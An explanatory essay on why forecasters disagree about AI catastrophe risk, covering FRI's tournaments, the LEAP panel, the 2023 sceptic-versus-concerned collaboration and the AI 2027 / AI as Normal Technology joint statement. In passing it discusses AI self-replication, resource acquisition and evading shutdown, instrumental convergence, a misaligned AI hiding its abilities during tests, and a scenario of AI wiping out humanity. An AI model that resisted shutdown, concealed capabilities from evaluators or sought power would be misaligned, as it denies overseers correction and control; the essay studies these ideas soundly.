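The difficulty is easy to show. Let r be each person's estimate of the risk and w the weight they earn by forecasting well. The weighted average of the estimates is

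(average of r) + Cov(w, r) / (average of w),

where Cov(w, r), the covariance, measures whether people with larger weights tend to give higher estimates. If accuracy and risk estimates are unrelated, the covariance is about zero and the weights make no difference. Listening only to the best forecasters then leaves the estimate roughly where it was, and they disagree among themselves about as much as everyone else does.

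The short-run questions were also poorly suited to separating the two camps. Morris, who wrote up FRI's plans for future tournaments with its staff, noted that participants who disagreed strongly about extinction often gave the same short-run forecasts, so the results could not strongly favor either camp. Karger had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found few short-run questions that divided them. In 2024 he said it would be wishful thinking to expect two years of results to show who was right.

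Someone concerned about AI risk could reply that hydrogen prices are irrelevant, and that on AI the experts were both more accurate and more worried. This is a fair reason to trust the experts more about the pace of AI, but a much weaker reason to trust them about extinction, because the superforecasters would still have been far less worried than the experts if they had expected AGI by 2070. Karger thought that even among the experts, people who disagreed about the cost of computing didn't disagree much about risk.

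Other ways of choosing whom to trust give conflicting answers. The participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower estimates of every risk, which favours the sceptics if skill at reciprocal scoring is a sign of good judgement. But Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, provided no catastrophe struck before advanced AI arrived. This figure isn't directly comparable with the superforecasters' 2.1 per cent for catastrophe, because a takeover is easier to achieve than the deaths of a tenth of humanity, but the different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap.

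The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, and some of them divide the groups more sharply. The experts gave a 9 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1 per cent. The experts gain log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits on the superforecasters if he does, while the superforecasters gain only log₂(0.99 / 0.91) ≈ 0.12 bits on the experts if he doesn't.

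### LEAP: the same questions, year after year

FRI's next large project on AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), is a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Karger had concluded from the tournament that surveying busy experts repeatedly was better than keeping them arguing online for four months.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported on the first surveys. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from the uncertainty each expert expressed, and about half from disagreement between experts. Most forecasts were far more modest than AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040.

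Experts and superforecasters in LEAP have moved closer together on AI's general impact. In a wave published in June 2026, FRI repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. It used a scale devised by Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The gap fell from 0.36 to 0.17 because the superforecasters' average rose more. The public's answers hardly changed.

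Superforecasters now expect AGI sooner than experts do. Both groups gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. In the 2022 tournament, which used a different definition and different experts, the superforecasters' date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts'. Superforecasters also expect faster progress on a measure from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. They gave 2028, and experts 2030, as the year when AI will succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours.

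Even those forecasts may have been too low. Both groups expected AI to manage tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes.

The superforecasters therefore seem to have learned more from watching AI improve than from four months of argument with experts, but they may still disagree with the experts about catastrophe. In the next wave, which FRI ran in May and June 2026, the experts gave a 62 per cent chance, and the superforecasters 70 per cent, that by 2050 AI would cause an accident or attack that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. An event of that size is far short of extinction. Someone can expect several and still think humanity will be fine, perhaps because such events would alarm governments into acting. FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid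 AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the wave after that, which covered AI's benefits, such as longer lives.

The experts' forecasts of catastrophe depended greatly on how fast they were told to assume AI would progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), their median probability that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 is 2 per cent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. For the same catastrophe by 2030, the figures are 0.08 per cent and 1 per cent.

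FRI also had to correct how it described one of LEAP's best-known results. It had written three scenarios for AI in 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid, and reported that the average expert gave the rapid one a 23 per cent chance. But the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality, which can differ from the chance that the scenario happens. A panellist who is certain that progress will be fairly slow, but expects 30 per cent of colleagues to call it "slow" and the rest "moderate", should answer 30 per cent for slow. Another, who sees a 51 per cent chance of unmistakably explosive progress and otherwise expects almost none, thinks that either everybody or nobody will choose "rapid". He could answer 51 per cent, the average of the two cases, or 100 per cent, the more likely case.

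After a forum writer called titotal and other critics objected, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) changed the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*. FRI now reports that the average expert expects 23 per cent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. It had previously presented the same figure as a probability.

Another critic objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress by 2030, with AI able to do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours and robots able to load and unload a dishwasher in some homes. Panellists who expected less had no separate option. A co-author of the report replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" included anything slower, and added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

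## The 2023 adversarial collaboration between sceptics and the concerned

After the tournament, some readers told FRI they doubted that the superforecasters had really taken in the case for worrying about AI. In April and May 2023, FRI responded with a smaller, more intensive project on AI alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account. FRI released it in March 2024, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025, five years before most of the project's questions were due to close.

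### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

FRI recruited eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all taken part in the tournament, put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent, and explained their forecasts well. For the concerned group, FRI wanted people likely to put that chance above 10 per cent. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the project, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

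Every participant forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left a large population and a working economy would not count.

The sceptics prepared by reading Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century in history, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The two groups then argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. FRI's staff moderated most of the calls and stepped in on the forum a few times when a debate turned combative.

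The main task was to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change people's minds about 2100. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned 33 of them into questions to be forecast in about ten minutes each, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four more detailed ones. For every question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the risk of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". FRI then calculated the risk of catastrophe that their answers implied if the answer was "no".

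Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Almost all the change in percentage points was in the concerned group's median, but each median changed by about a fifth of its starting value. The concerned group's median went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 167 times.

Discussion accounts for only part of this. Six of the concerned lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of these three lowered their forecast from 60 to 30 per cent. Another participant went from 65 to 55 per cent because the forum had persuaded them to give more weight to futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one changed theirs to correct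 a typing error.

Other adversarial collaborations have a somewhat better record of changing minds. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of participants reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift, and most of the rest said it was complicated. But some of those scholars had new experiments to react to, while the 22 people in FRI's project had mostly each other's arguments and the news.

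### Did they understand each other?

FRI considered four explanations for the disagreement. The two sides might not have engaged with each other properly. They might expect different things to happen by 2030, or they might agree about what will happen by then but expect different things later. Or they might disagree about matters much more general than AI.

There is fairly good evidence that participants engaged well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the end, everyone listed the three best arguments on each side, and the lists mostly matched. For the sceptical side, both groups cited the many things that would have to go wrong, the difficulty of killing everybody, the lack of real examples, and people's ability to respond in time. For the concerned side, both cited fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, careless developers,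 and *instrumental convergence*, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, a reader pointed out that the concerned group's own list began with the claim that many things must go *right* for humanity to survive. The sceptics' version of the list left out this claim.

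Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against misunderstanding as an explanation for the disagreement "moderate" in most of their report and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because a person can list an opponent's arguments without feeling their force, as Ngo found with Yudkowsky's in 2021. But it is no longer plausible that the sceptics were unpersuaded because they had never heard the arguments.

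### How much a question could teach

To compare possible cruxes, FRI needed a measure of how much each would change people's minds. Suppose a person gives an event the probability q, and would put the risk of catastrophe at p₁ if it happened and at p₀ if it didn't. Their risk today must then be

p = q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₀.

The *value of information* of the event is how much the person expects to learn from finding out whether it happened. FRI defines it as

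q·K(p₁, p) + (1 − q)·K(p₀, p),

where K(a, p) = a·log(a/p) + (1 − a)·log((1 − a)/(1 − p)). K is the improvement a forecaster should expect in their logarithmic score from replacing the old estimate p with the new estimate a, if a is right. It is zero when a equals p and grows as they move apart, so a good question needs a reasonable chance of producing a large change.

FRI gives the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would put the risk at 28 per cent if it did. Her risk if it didn't must be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28)/0.65, or about 15.7 per cent. With logarithms to base 10, learning whether AI will do this is worth 0.0045 to her. That is about 2 per cent of the 0.217 it would be worth to know for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

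FRI usually reports this percentage because the raw values are hard to compare between the groups. Somebody who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent is already almost certain of the answer, so the oracle would be worth about 70 times as much to somebody who puts it at 25 per cent.

At least half of the concerned participants had a question worth at least 5 per cent as much as the oracle, and at least half of the sceptics had one worth at least 9.5 per cent as much. Most people would call even a 5 per cent question important. For example, a question can reach that mark for a concerned participant whose estimate is 25 per cent if it has a one in five chance of lowering the estimate to 6 per cent and otherwise raises it to just under 30 per cent.

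### Who expects whom to move

A question can be informative for both sides without reducing their disagreement. FRI's second measure, the *value of discrimination*, is how much two people should expect their disagreement to shrink, on average, once they know the answer. If it is negative, they should expect their disagreement to grow.

The equation for p limits this. A person's expected future estimate is q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₀, which equals p, so nobody can consistently expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average. One of the sceptics had said there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that events of the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. During a call, they realised that their forecast must therefore already be too low, and raised it tenfold, to one in ten million.

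Now add a second person, who gives the event the probability r. They expect the first person's future estimate to average r·p₁ + (1 − r)·p₀, which differs from today's estimate by

(r − q)(p₁ − p₀).

If the two agree about the chance of the event, r equals q and the expected change is zero. Each may know that the other will change their mind a good deal once the answer is in, but neither can expect the other to move in one direction on average. To expect that, they have to disagree about how likely the event is, and the event has to affect the view of the person expected to move.

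With an ideal crux, therefore, two people disagree only about how likely the event is. In another of FRI's examples, Alice puts the risk at 1 per cent and Bob at 40. Both would say 90 per cent if AI set off explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1 per cent if it didn't. They differ only because she gives such growth a 1 per cent chance and he gives it 44. Waiting until 2030 would remove almost all of their disagreement.

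### Why the best crux closes only 5 per cent of the gap

FRI found that the best question for bringing people together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and evade being switched off "in the wild". FRI compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, 121 pairs in all. This question, in its quick or detailed version, was the best crux for 49 of those pairs, while the runner-up was the best crux for only seven.

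FRI's figure of 5 per cent comes from the pair in the middle of the ranking, a sceptic and a concerned participant with the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if evaluators find all three abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that they find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

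Blake thinks Yael overestimates the chance of a "yes", so he should expect her estimate to fall by (0.315 − 0.15) × (30.5 − 19.4), or about 1.8 points. She should expect his to rise by about 0.004 points, because he would barely react to either answer.

FRI sets the chance of a "yes" at 22 per cent, a compromise between the two forecasts (the geometric mean of their odds). The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or just under 21.7 points, which is about 1 point (4.6 per cent) less than today. FRI reports a slightly larger reduction of 1.2 points (5.35 per cent) because it measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then converts the percentage back into points.

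Yael's own forecast implies no expected narrowing of the gap. The expected convergence comes entirely from giving some weight to Blake's view that the abilities are less likely to appear. If they do appear, the two will be further apart than they are now, because both will become more worried, but Yael much more so. The gap narrows mainly if the abilities don't appear and Yael, the concerned participant, becomes slightly less worried, whereas people tend to expect a good crux to make two sides meet in the middle.

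The group medians show the same pattern. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate tenfold after a "yes", from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but gives a "yes" only a 1 per cent chance. The median concerned participant gives a "yes" a 25 per cent chance, and would lower their risk estimate from 25 to about 23 per cent after a "no".

The sceptics' low starting point rules out much bigger movements. Someone at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently give more than a one in ten chance that their estimate will rise above 1 per cent, because a one in ten chance of reaching 1 per cent already accounts for the full 0.1 per cent. Large expected convergence was therefore possible only if the concerned group thought something would probably frighten the sceptics, or the sceptics thought something would probably calm the concerned group.

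FRI checked how much each group should expect the other to learn by combining one group's probabilities for an outcome with the other group's reactions to it. The METR question was about 120 times as informative to the median sceptic under the concerned group's forecast as under the sceptics' own. A concerned participant could reasonably have told a sceptic to expect a bigger surprise than the sceptic anticipated, and offered to bet on it.

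### Where the questions stand in 2026

As of December 2026, the METR question cannot resolve "no" for another four years. It could resolve "yes" sooner, but evaluators would have to confirm all three abilities under real conditions or something very close to them. Two of the concerned participants thought that evading shutdown would be much harder for an AI than copying itself or finding resources. The wording is also ambiguous, because "evade being deactivated" could describe software that starts a new copy whenever one fails, or the far harder and far more alarming case of an AI that breaks into secured computers and hides there.

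The concerned participants disagreed about whether a "yes" would be bad news. Five would have raised their estimates by between 5 and 20 points, but Ume, another alias, would have dropped from 60 per cent to 3. Ume reasoned that a misaligned AI clever enough to have these abilities would be unlikely to reveal them in a test, so one that demonstrated them and did no harm was probably aligned.

Another of the project's questions appears to have been answered already. FRI asked whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's open problems or one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and the AI proof of it in November 2026 should count if the judges agree that AI supplied the key pieces. The median sceptic had put the chance of a yes at 20 per cent and the median concerned participant at 10 per cent, so the sceptics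 would earn one bit of epistemic credit.

The question has almost no bearing on the dispute. Its value of information was zero for the median sceptic and 0.3 per cent of the oracle's for the median concerned participant. Most questions about what AI would be able to do were also weak cruxes, as was the question of whether American economic growth would speed up in the 2020s.

### Each side waits for its own people

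These were the questions resolving by 2030 that FRI ranked highest for each group. FRI ranked them by raw value of information, so the percentages of the oracle's value aren't always in descending order.

| Sceptics | Share of oracle | Concerned | Share of oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 1.15% | Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 2.43% |
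| Top superforecasters give a 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | Two great powers are formally at war for at least a year | 2.04% |
| AI swings a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.03% | Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities | 1.35% |
| Developers shut down a $10 million AI after it seeks power | 0.04% | Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% |

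Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups' main uncertainties hardly overlap, except that both care what their peers think. That conclusion depends partly on how the researchers rank the questions. The METR question gives the median sceptic 0.9 per cent of the oracle's value, which would put it second on the sceptics' list if the questions were ordered by percentage. The order is also fragile because each group has only eleven people. When FRI repeatedly resampled the participants, most of the sceptics' ranking was noise, though the question about superforecasters stayed ahead of each of the others about three quarters of the time.

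The five researchers were Christiano, Soares, Ngo, Shah and Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. The first four had taken part in the 2021 conversations. If three of the five said their estimates had halved, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6 per cent. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their estimates at all. One explained that these people "seem to think very differently to me", so if they couldn't convince him now, he saw little reason to follow them later.

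This made the question the most divisive one. In the pair FRI uses to illustrate it, a concerned participant called Riley put the risk at 30 per cent and gave the researchers a 20 per cent chance of becoming less worried. Riley would go down to 15 per cent if they did and up to 33.8 per cent if they didn't. The sceptic, Claire, gave them a 1 per cent chance. By the formula above, Claire should expect Riley's estimate to rise by 3.6 percentage points, (0.01 − 0.20) × (15 − 33.8), and her own to stay the same. Christiano, one of the researchers, has since grown more alarmed.

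Participants probably meant that whatever changed the minds of peers whose judgement they trust would presumably convince them too, not that they would copy those peers. But a crux of this kind only replaces one question with another, because somebody still has to find the evidence that would convince the peers.

FRI also asked whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15 per cent in some year up to 2070. This question mattered more to the concerned group than any that resolved by 2030. The concerned group's median forecast was 43 per cent and the sceptics' was 2 per cent, and every concerned forecast was higher than every sceptical one. But the participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 would have become more worried, eight less worried, and four neither more nor less worried.

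Vincent, a concerned participant, thought explosive growth would show that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, and would have put the risk at 60 per cent if it occurred. Stella, also concerned, would have lowered her estimate to 1 per cent. She had noticed that FRI's definition excluded output from AI outside human control, so growth that met it would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems. The bettors of August 2026 chose a similar threshold for the United States. Their bet may well settle who was right about growth without resolving the disagreement about danger.

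### The next thousand years

Expectations about the years after 2030 explain much more of the disagreement. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven sceptics answering never.

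FRI called three sceptics to ask what would happen in those centuries. They expected slow progress in robotics and, as with self-driving cars, a long tail of important tasks that still needed people. They also thought that society might decide against using powerful AI or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20 per cent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 without deploying it widely, while the median concerned participant gave 4 per cent.

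The groups came closest to agreeing on the wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, which included extinction, a halving of the population, and a world in which AI had made most people miserable. The sceptics put the chance of at least one of these at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) made this its idea of the week.

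| At least one of these disasters happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

(The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100 per cent because each is the median of a separate set of answers.)

Most of the narrowing comes from the wider definition. For existential catastrophe before 2100, the concerned group's final median was 167 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of disasters over the same period, it was less than five times as high. Extending the period to a thousand years reduces the ratio to about 1.3. So the sceptics mainly doubted that AI could cause an existential catastrophe before 2100. They were not especially confident that it would turn out well, and several called their own estimates worryingly high.

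Besides slow progress, one of the sceptics' two main reasons for thinking extinction unlikely was the practical difficulty of killing everybody. This can explain only part of the disagreement, because the groups were still far apart on whether AI would kill at least 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median forecast was 1 per cent, and the concerned group's was 32 per cent.

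The sceptics also saw no reason for an AI to want to kill everyone. Blake asked who would hunt down every last cockroach on Earth, and thought that a superintelligence might be content with some solar panels and higher mathematics. The concerned participants replied that an AI wouldn't need to hate anyone, because it might use the Earth's materials for something else, or get rid of people to make sure they couldn't resist or retaliate. Ngo, Shah and Yudkowsky had debated much the same issue in 2021. None of FRI's questions for 2030 tests this disagreement directly, though the METR question comes fairly close.

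### What counts as an extraordinary claim

The last explanation is that the groups reason differently about the future in general. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that a species which had lasted hundreds of thousands of years would die out within a lifetime, while the concerned thought it was that humans would go on flourishing alongside something much cleverer than they are.

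Teshi, a participant on the concerned side, said the two sides differ in which outcome they treat as the default. Sceptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive. If there are four conditions, each with a 60 per cent chance, the probability that all four hold is 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent. The risk of catastrophe is then 13 per cent if catastrophe requires all four, but 87 per cent if survival does. Two people can therefore be equally careful about every step and still reach very different estimates. Unfortunately, the sceptics' summaries left this argument out.

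Blake defended the sceptics' distrust of long theoretical arguments by citing the "population bomb" and millennium bug predictions, which had both sounded well reasoned at the time. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader objected that this distrust shows a difference in worldview only if the concerned also trust such arguments on other subjects. Trusting them only about AI may be special pleading. Another reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory of why it will happen, whereas someone who expects no break can point to the record.

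The first reader accepted this explanation but thought the concerned still had a problem, because complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. This one had not persuaded people chosen for their forecasting record, who had little to lose by admitting a risk of 2 or 3 per cent.

Two things weaken that point. The superforecasters' record comes mostly from questions that close within two years, and FRI did not pick them at random. It picked people who were still below 1 per cent after months of argument in the tournament, which excluded anyone the case for concern had persuaded. On the other side, it looked for people it expected to be above 10 per cent. The project is good evidence that committed people on both sides are hard to persuade, but much weaker evidence about how an open-minded newcomer would react.

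### Vague questions and unequal effort

Several participants complained that they couldn't tell what they were forecasting. One question was whether there would be four peer-reviewed examples of instrumental convergence in AI models. Wesley, a concerned participant, said his answers depended so heavily on who was judging that the forecast was "essentially meaningless". Both groups thought instrumental convergence was central to the dispute, but the question was worth nothing to the median member of either group, apparently because it was poorly worded.

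Vague questions can also create disagreement. Alex Lawsen, who commented on the report, gave the example of asking whether an AI will resist being shut down. Somebody who expects dangerous AI will picture a system that defies governments, while somebody who doesn't will picture one that resists only in some technical sense. They may say they would react very differently to a "yes", even if they would react the same way to any particular event. A sceptic might also worry about some of the judges, since FRI left several decisions to panels of Open Philanthropy researchers, although half the panel for the main question would come from staff who work on global health.

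The difference in effort is harder to interpret. FRI paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week, and the sceptics chose to do more than twice as much work as the concerned. The sceptics also had extra reading and sessions with experts from the other camp, while the concerned had no comparable course in sceptical thinking. The concerned may have needed less time because they had worked on the subject for years. But the project was a much more thorough test of whether serious exposure to the opposing case would change the sceptics' minds than of whether it would change the minds of the concerned.

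Participants' answers could change when they put in more effort. FRI asked twice about "escalating warning shots", in which AI causes one disaster and then a larger one within three years. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37 per cent if this happened. In the one-hour version the figure was 17 per cent, so what had seemed one of the worst possible signs now seemed mildly reassuring. Individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 per cent. FRI had calculated the value of most of its cruxes from ten-minute forecasts.

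## The joint statement by the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology described opposite futures. They were published within two weeks of each other in April 2025, by coincidence, and made the camps behind them famous. In July, members of the two camps spent two days looking for questions that divided them, as FRI's participants had done for eight weeks, and found almost no disagreements about the next few years. That autumn they published a list of what they agreed on.

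### Two pictures of the next decade

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that trains AI mainly to speed up AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made the text more readable. In early 2026 OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50 per cent faster than they would without AI, and by January 2027 they improve three times as fast. During 2027 AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at everything. The story has two endings, a "race" in which AI wipes out humanity and a more hopeful "slowdown".

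Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for the other two. The most likely year comes before the median when a forecaster thinks AGI could arrive a little earlier than that year or much later. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Adding detail makes a scenario easier to check but less likely to come true as a whole.

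The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. Their companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), explains that researchers must develop a capability, companies must turn it into products, people must learn to use them, and organisations and laws must adapt. Each stage takes time, and more capable AI does little to shorten the later ones. American air traffic controllers, for example, still use mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious.

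Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to danger. They argue that AI does harm when somebody deploys it, so society has many opportunities to intervene. They also think that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that controlling it doesn't look especially hard. They therefore favour resilience, meaning the ability to cope with whatever goes wrong. In a passage that the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

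### A crux for one side

In July 2025 Alexander published a reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. He considered recursive self-improvement a crux and was surprised that *AI as Normal Technology* hardly mentioned it. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they didn't consider it a crux, because an AI cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. But they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if somebody achieved recursive self-improvement. That makes it at least a weak crux for them. They didn't say how much more likely, which Alexander would have needed to know.

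The two sides also misunderstood each other about forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of humans at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander objected that there was no reason to expect evolution on the savannah to have made humans perfect forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't think biology sets the limit of human ability, because people also have tools, including AI. After reading his reply several times, they still couldn't work out where they and Alexander disagreed.

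Narayanan and Kapoor declined to write a point-by-point reply and offered moderated conversations instead, which they had found more useful. Narayanan had already debated Kokotajlo on the podcast Bankless. When Kokotajlo's group asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor said it would look much like 2025. They refused to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think long-range scenarios make sense only to people who already share the other side's worldview. Their position is coherent, but it gives their opponents few predictions to test.

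The two-day search took place at a workshop on automating AI research, run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants easily talked past each other because they had different models of how automation works. In one model, AI takes over more and more of the research, and each advance makes the next one faster. In another, the work that AI can't do holds everything back. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

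1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If AI does 80 per cent of research 100 times as fast, research as a whole goes only 4.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than 5 times as fast. An optimist about automation will say that faster research will soon allow AI to do the remaining 20 per cent. A sceptic will say that people still do that part because it is a harder kind of work. Both can see the automated share rise from 60 to 80 per cent without changing their minds. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the dispute in advance.

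### Eleven agreements

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who had attended the workshop, brought the two groups together and wrote a first draft of a joint statement. In November Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it in the magazine Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. Six of their eleven agreements are mainly about what AI is or will be like:

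| Subject | Both sides | Authors of *AI 2027* | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | A normal technology that spreads gradually | It may stop being normal slightly earlier | Its effects follow those of earlier technologies |
| Strong AGI in the next decade | Would not be normal | More likely than not | Not expected, because it needs long experience in the real world |
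| Existing benchmarks | AI will match or beat experts on most of them within a few years | Some are important evidence about automated AI research | High scores don't mean AI can do the job |
| Everyday tasks, such as booking a flight | AI may still be unreliable at the end of 2029 | Probably fixed within ten years | Likely to take much longer |
| Importance of AI | At least equal to the internet's | Soon greater than that of any earlier technology | Transformative, but slowed by adoption |
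| Alignment | Unsolved, so other safeguards are needed | Essential for strong AGI, because other controls will fail | Helpful, but other controls can do much of the work |

The other five are largely about policy. Nobody should give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems. Developers should be open about safety, accept independent audits and protect whistleblowers, and governments should build their own expertise. It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy. If AI began to improve very rapidly inside a company, keeping this secret would be dangerous.

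Both sides also expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though *AI 2027* only barely agreed. By the time of the statement, Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, all later than their April medians. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029.

### What a list of agreements can and can't do

A double crux must be a claim that the two sides dispute, so a list of agreements won't contain one. The list still helps rule out bad cruxes, because an event that both sides expect can hardly favour either of them. Suppose one side had given the benchmarks a 90 per cent chance of being saturated by 2028 and the other 85 per cent. If that happened, it would favour the first side by only log₂(0.90 / 0.85) ≈ 0.08 bits.

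The agreement about strong AGI in the next decade comes much closer to a double crux. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if somebody develops and deploys it by then, their view has failed or is no longer useful. Their opponents think somebody probably will. The two sides therefore agree on what strong AGI by then would mean for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but disagree about whether it will happen, which is what Sabien asks of people who look for a double crux.

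It may take ten years to check which side is right. Both sides expect AI to look fairly normal until strong AGI is close, so the years before it provide little evidence. Yudkowsky and Christiano found much the same problem when they debated takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor also regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, and have argued that people might not recognise AGI even after somebody had built it. The two sides could therefore end up arguing about whether strong AGI had arrived.

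*AI 2027* makes no equally clear concession in the statement, though AI Futures Project has said elsewhere what would lengthen its timelines. For example, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that if nobody at the AI companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, this would be a pretty good reason to expect it later. That would change the project's dates but not necessarily its view of what happens afterwards.

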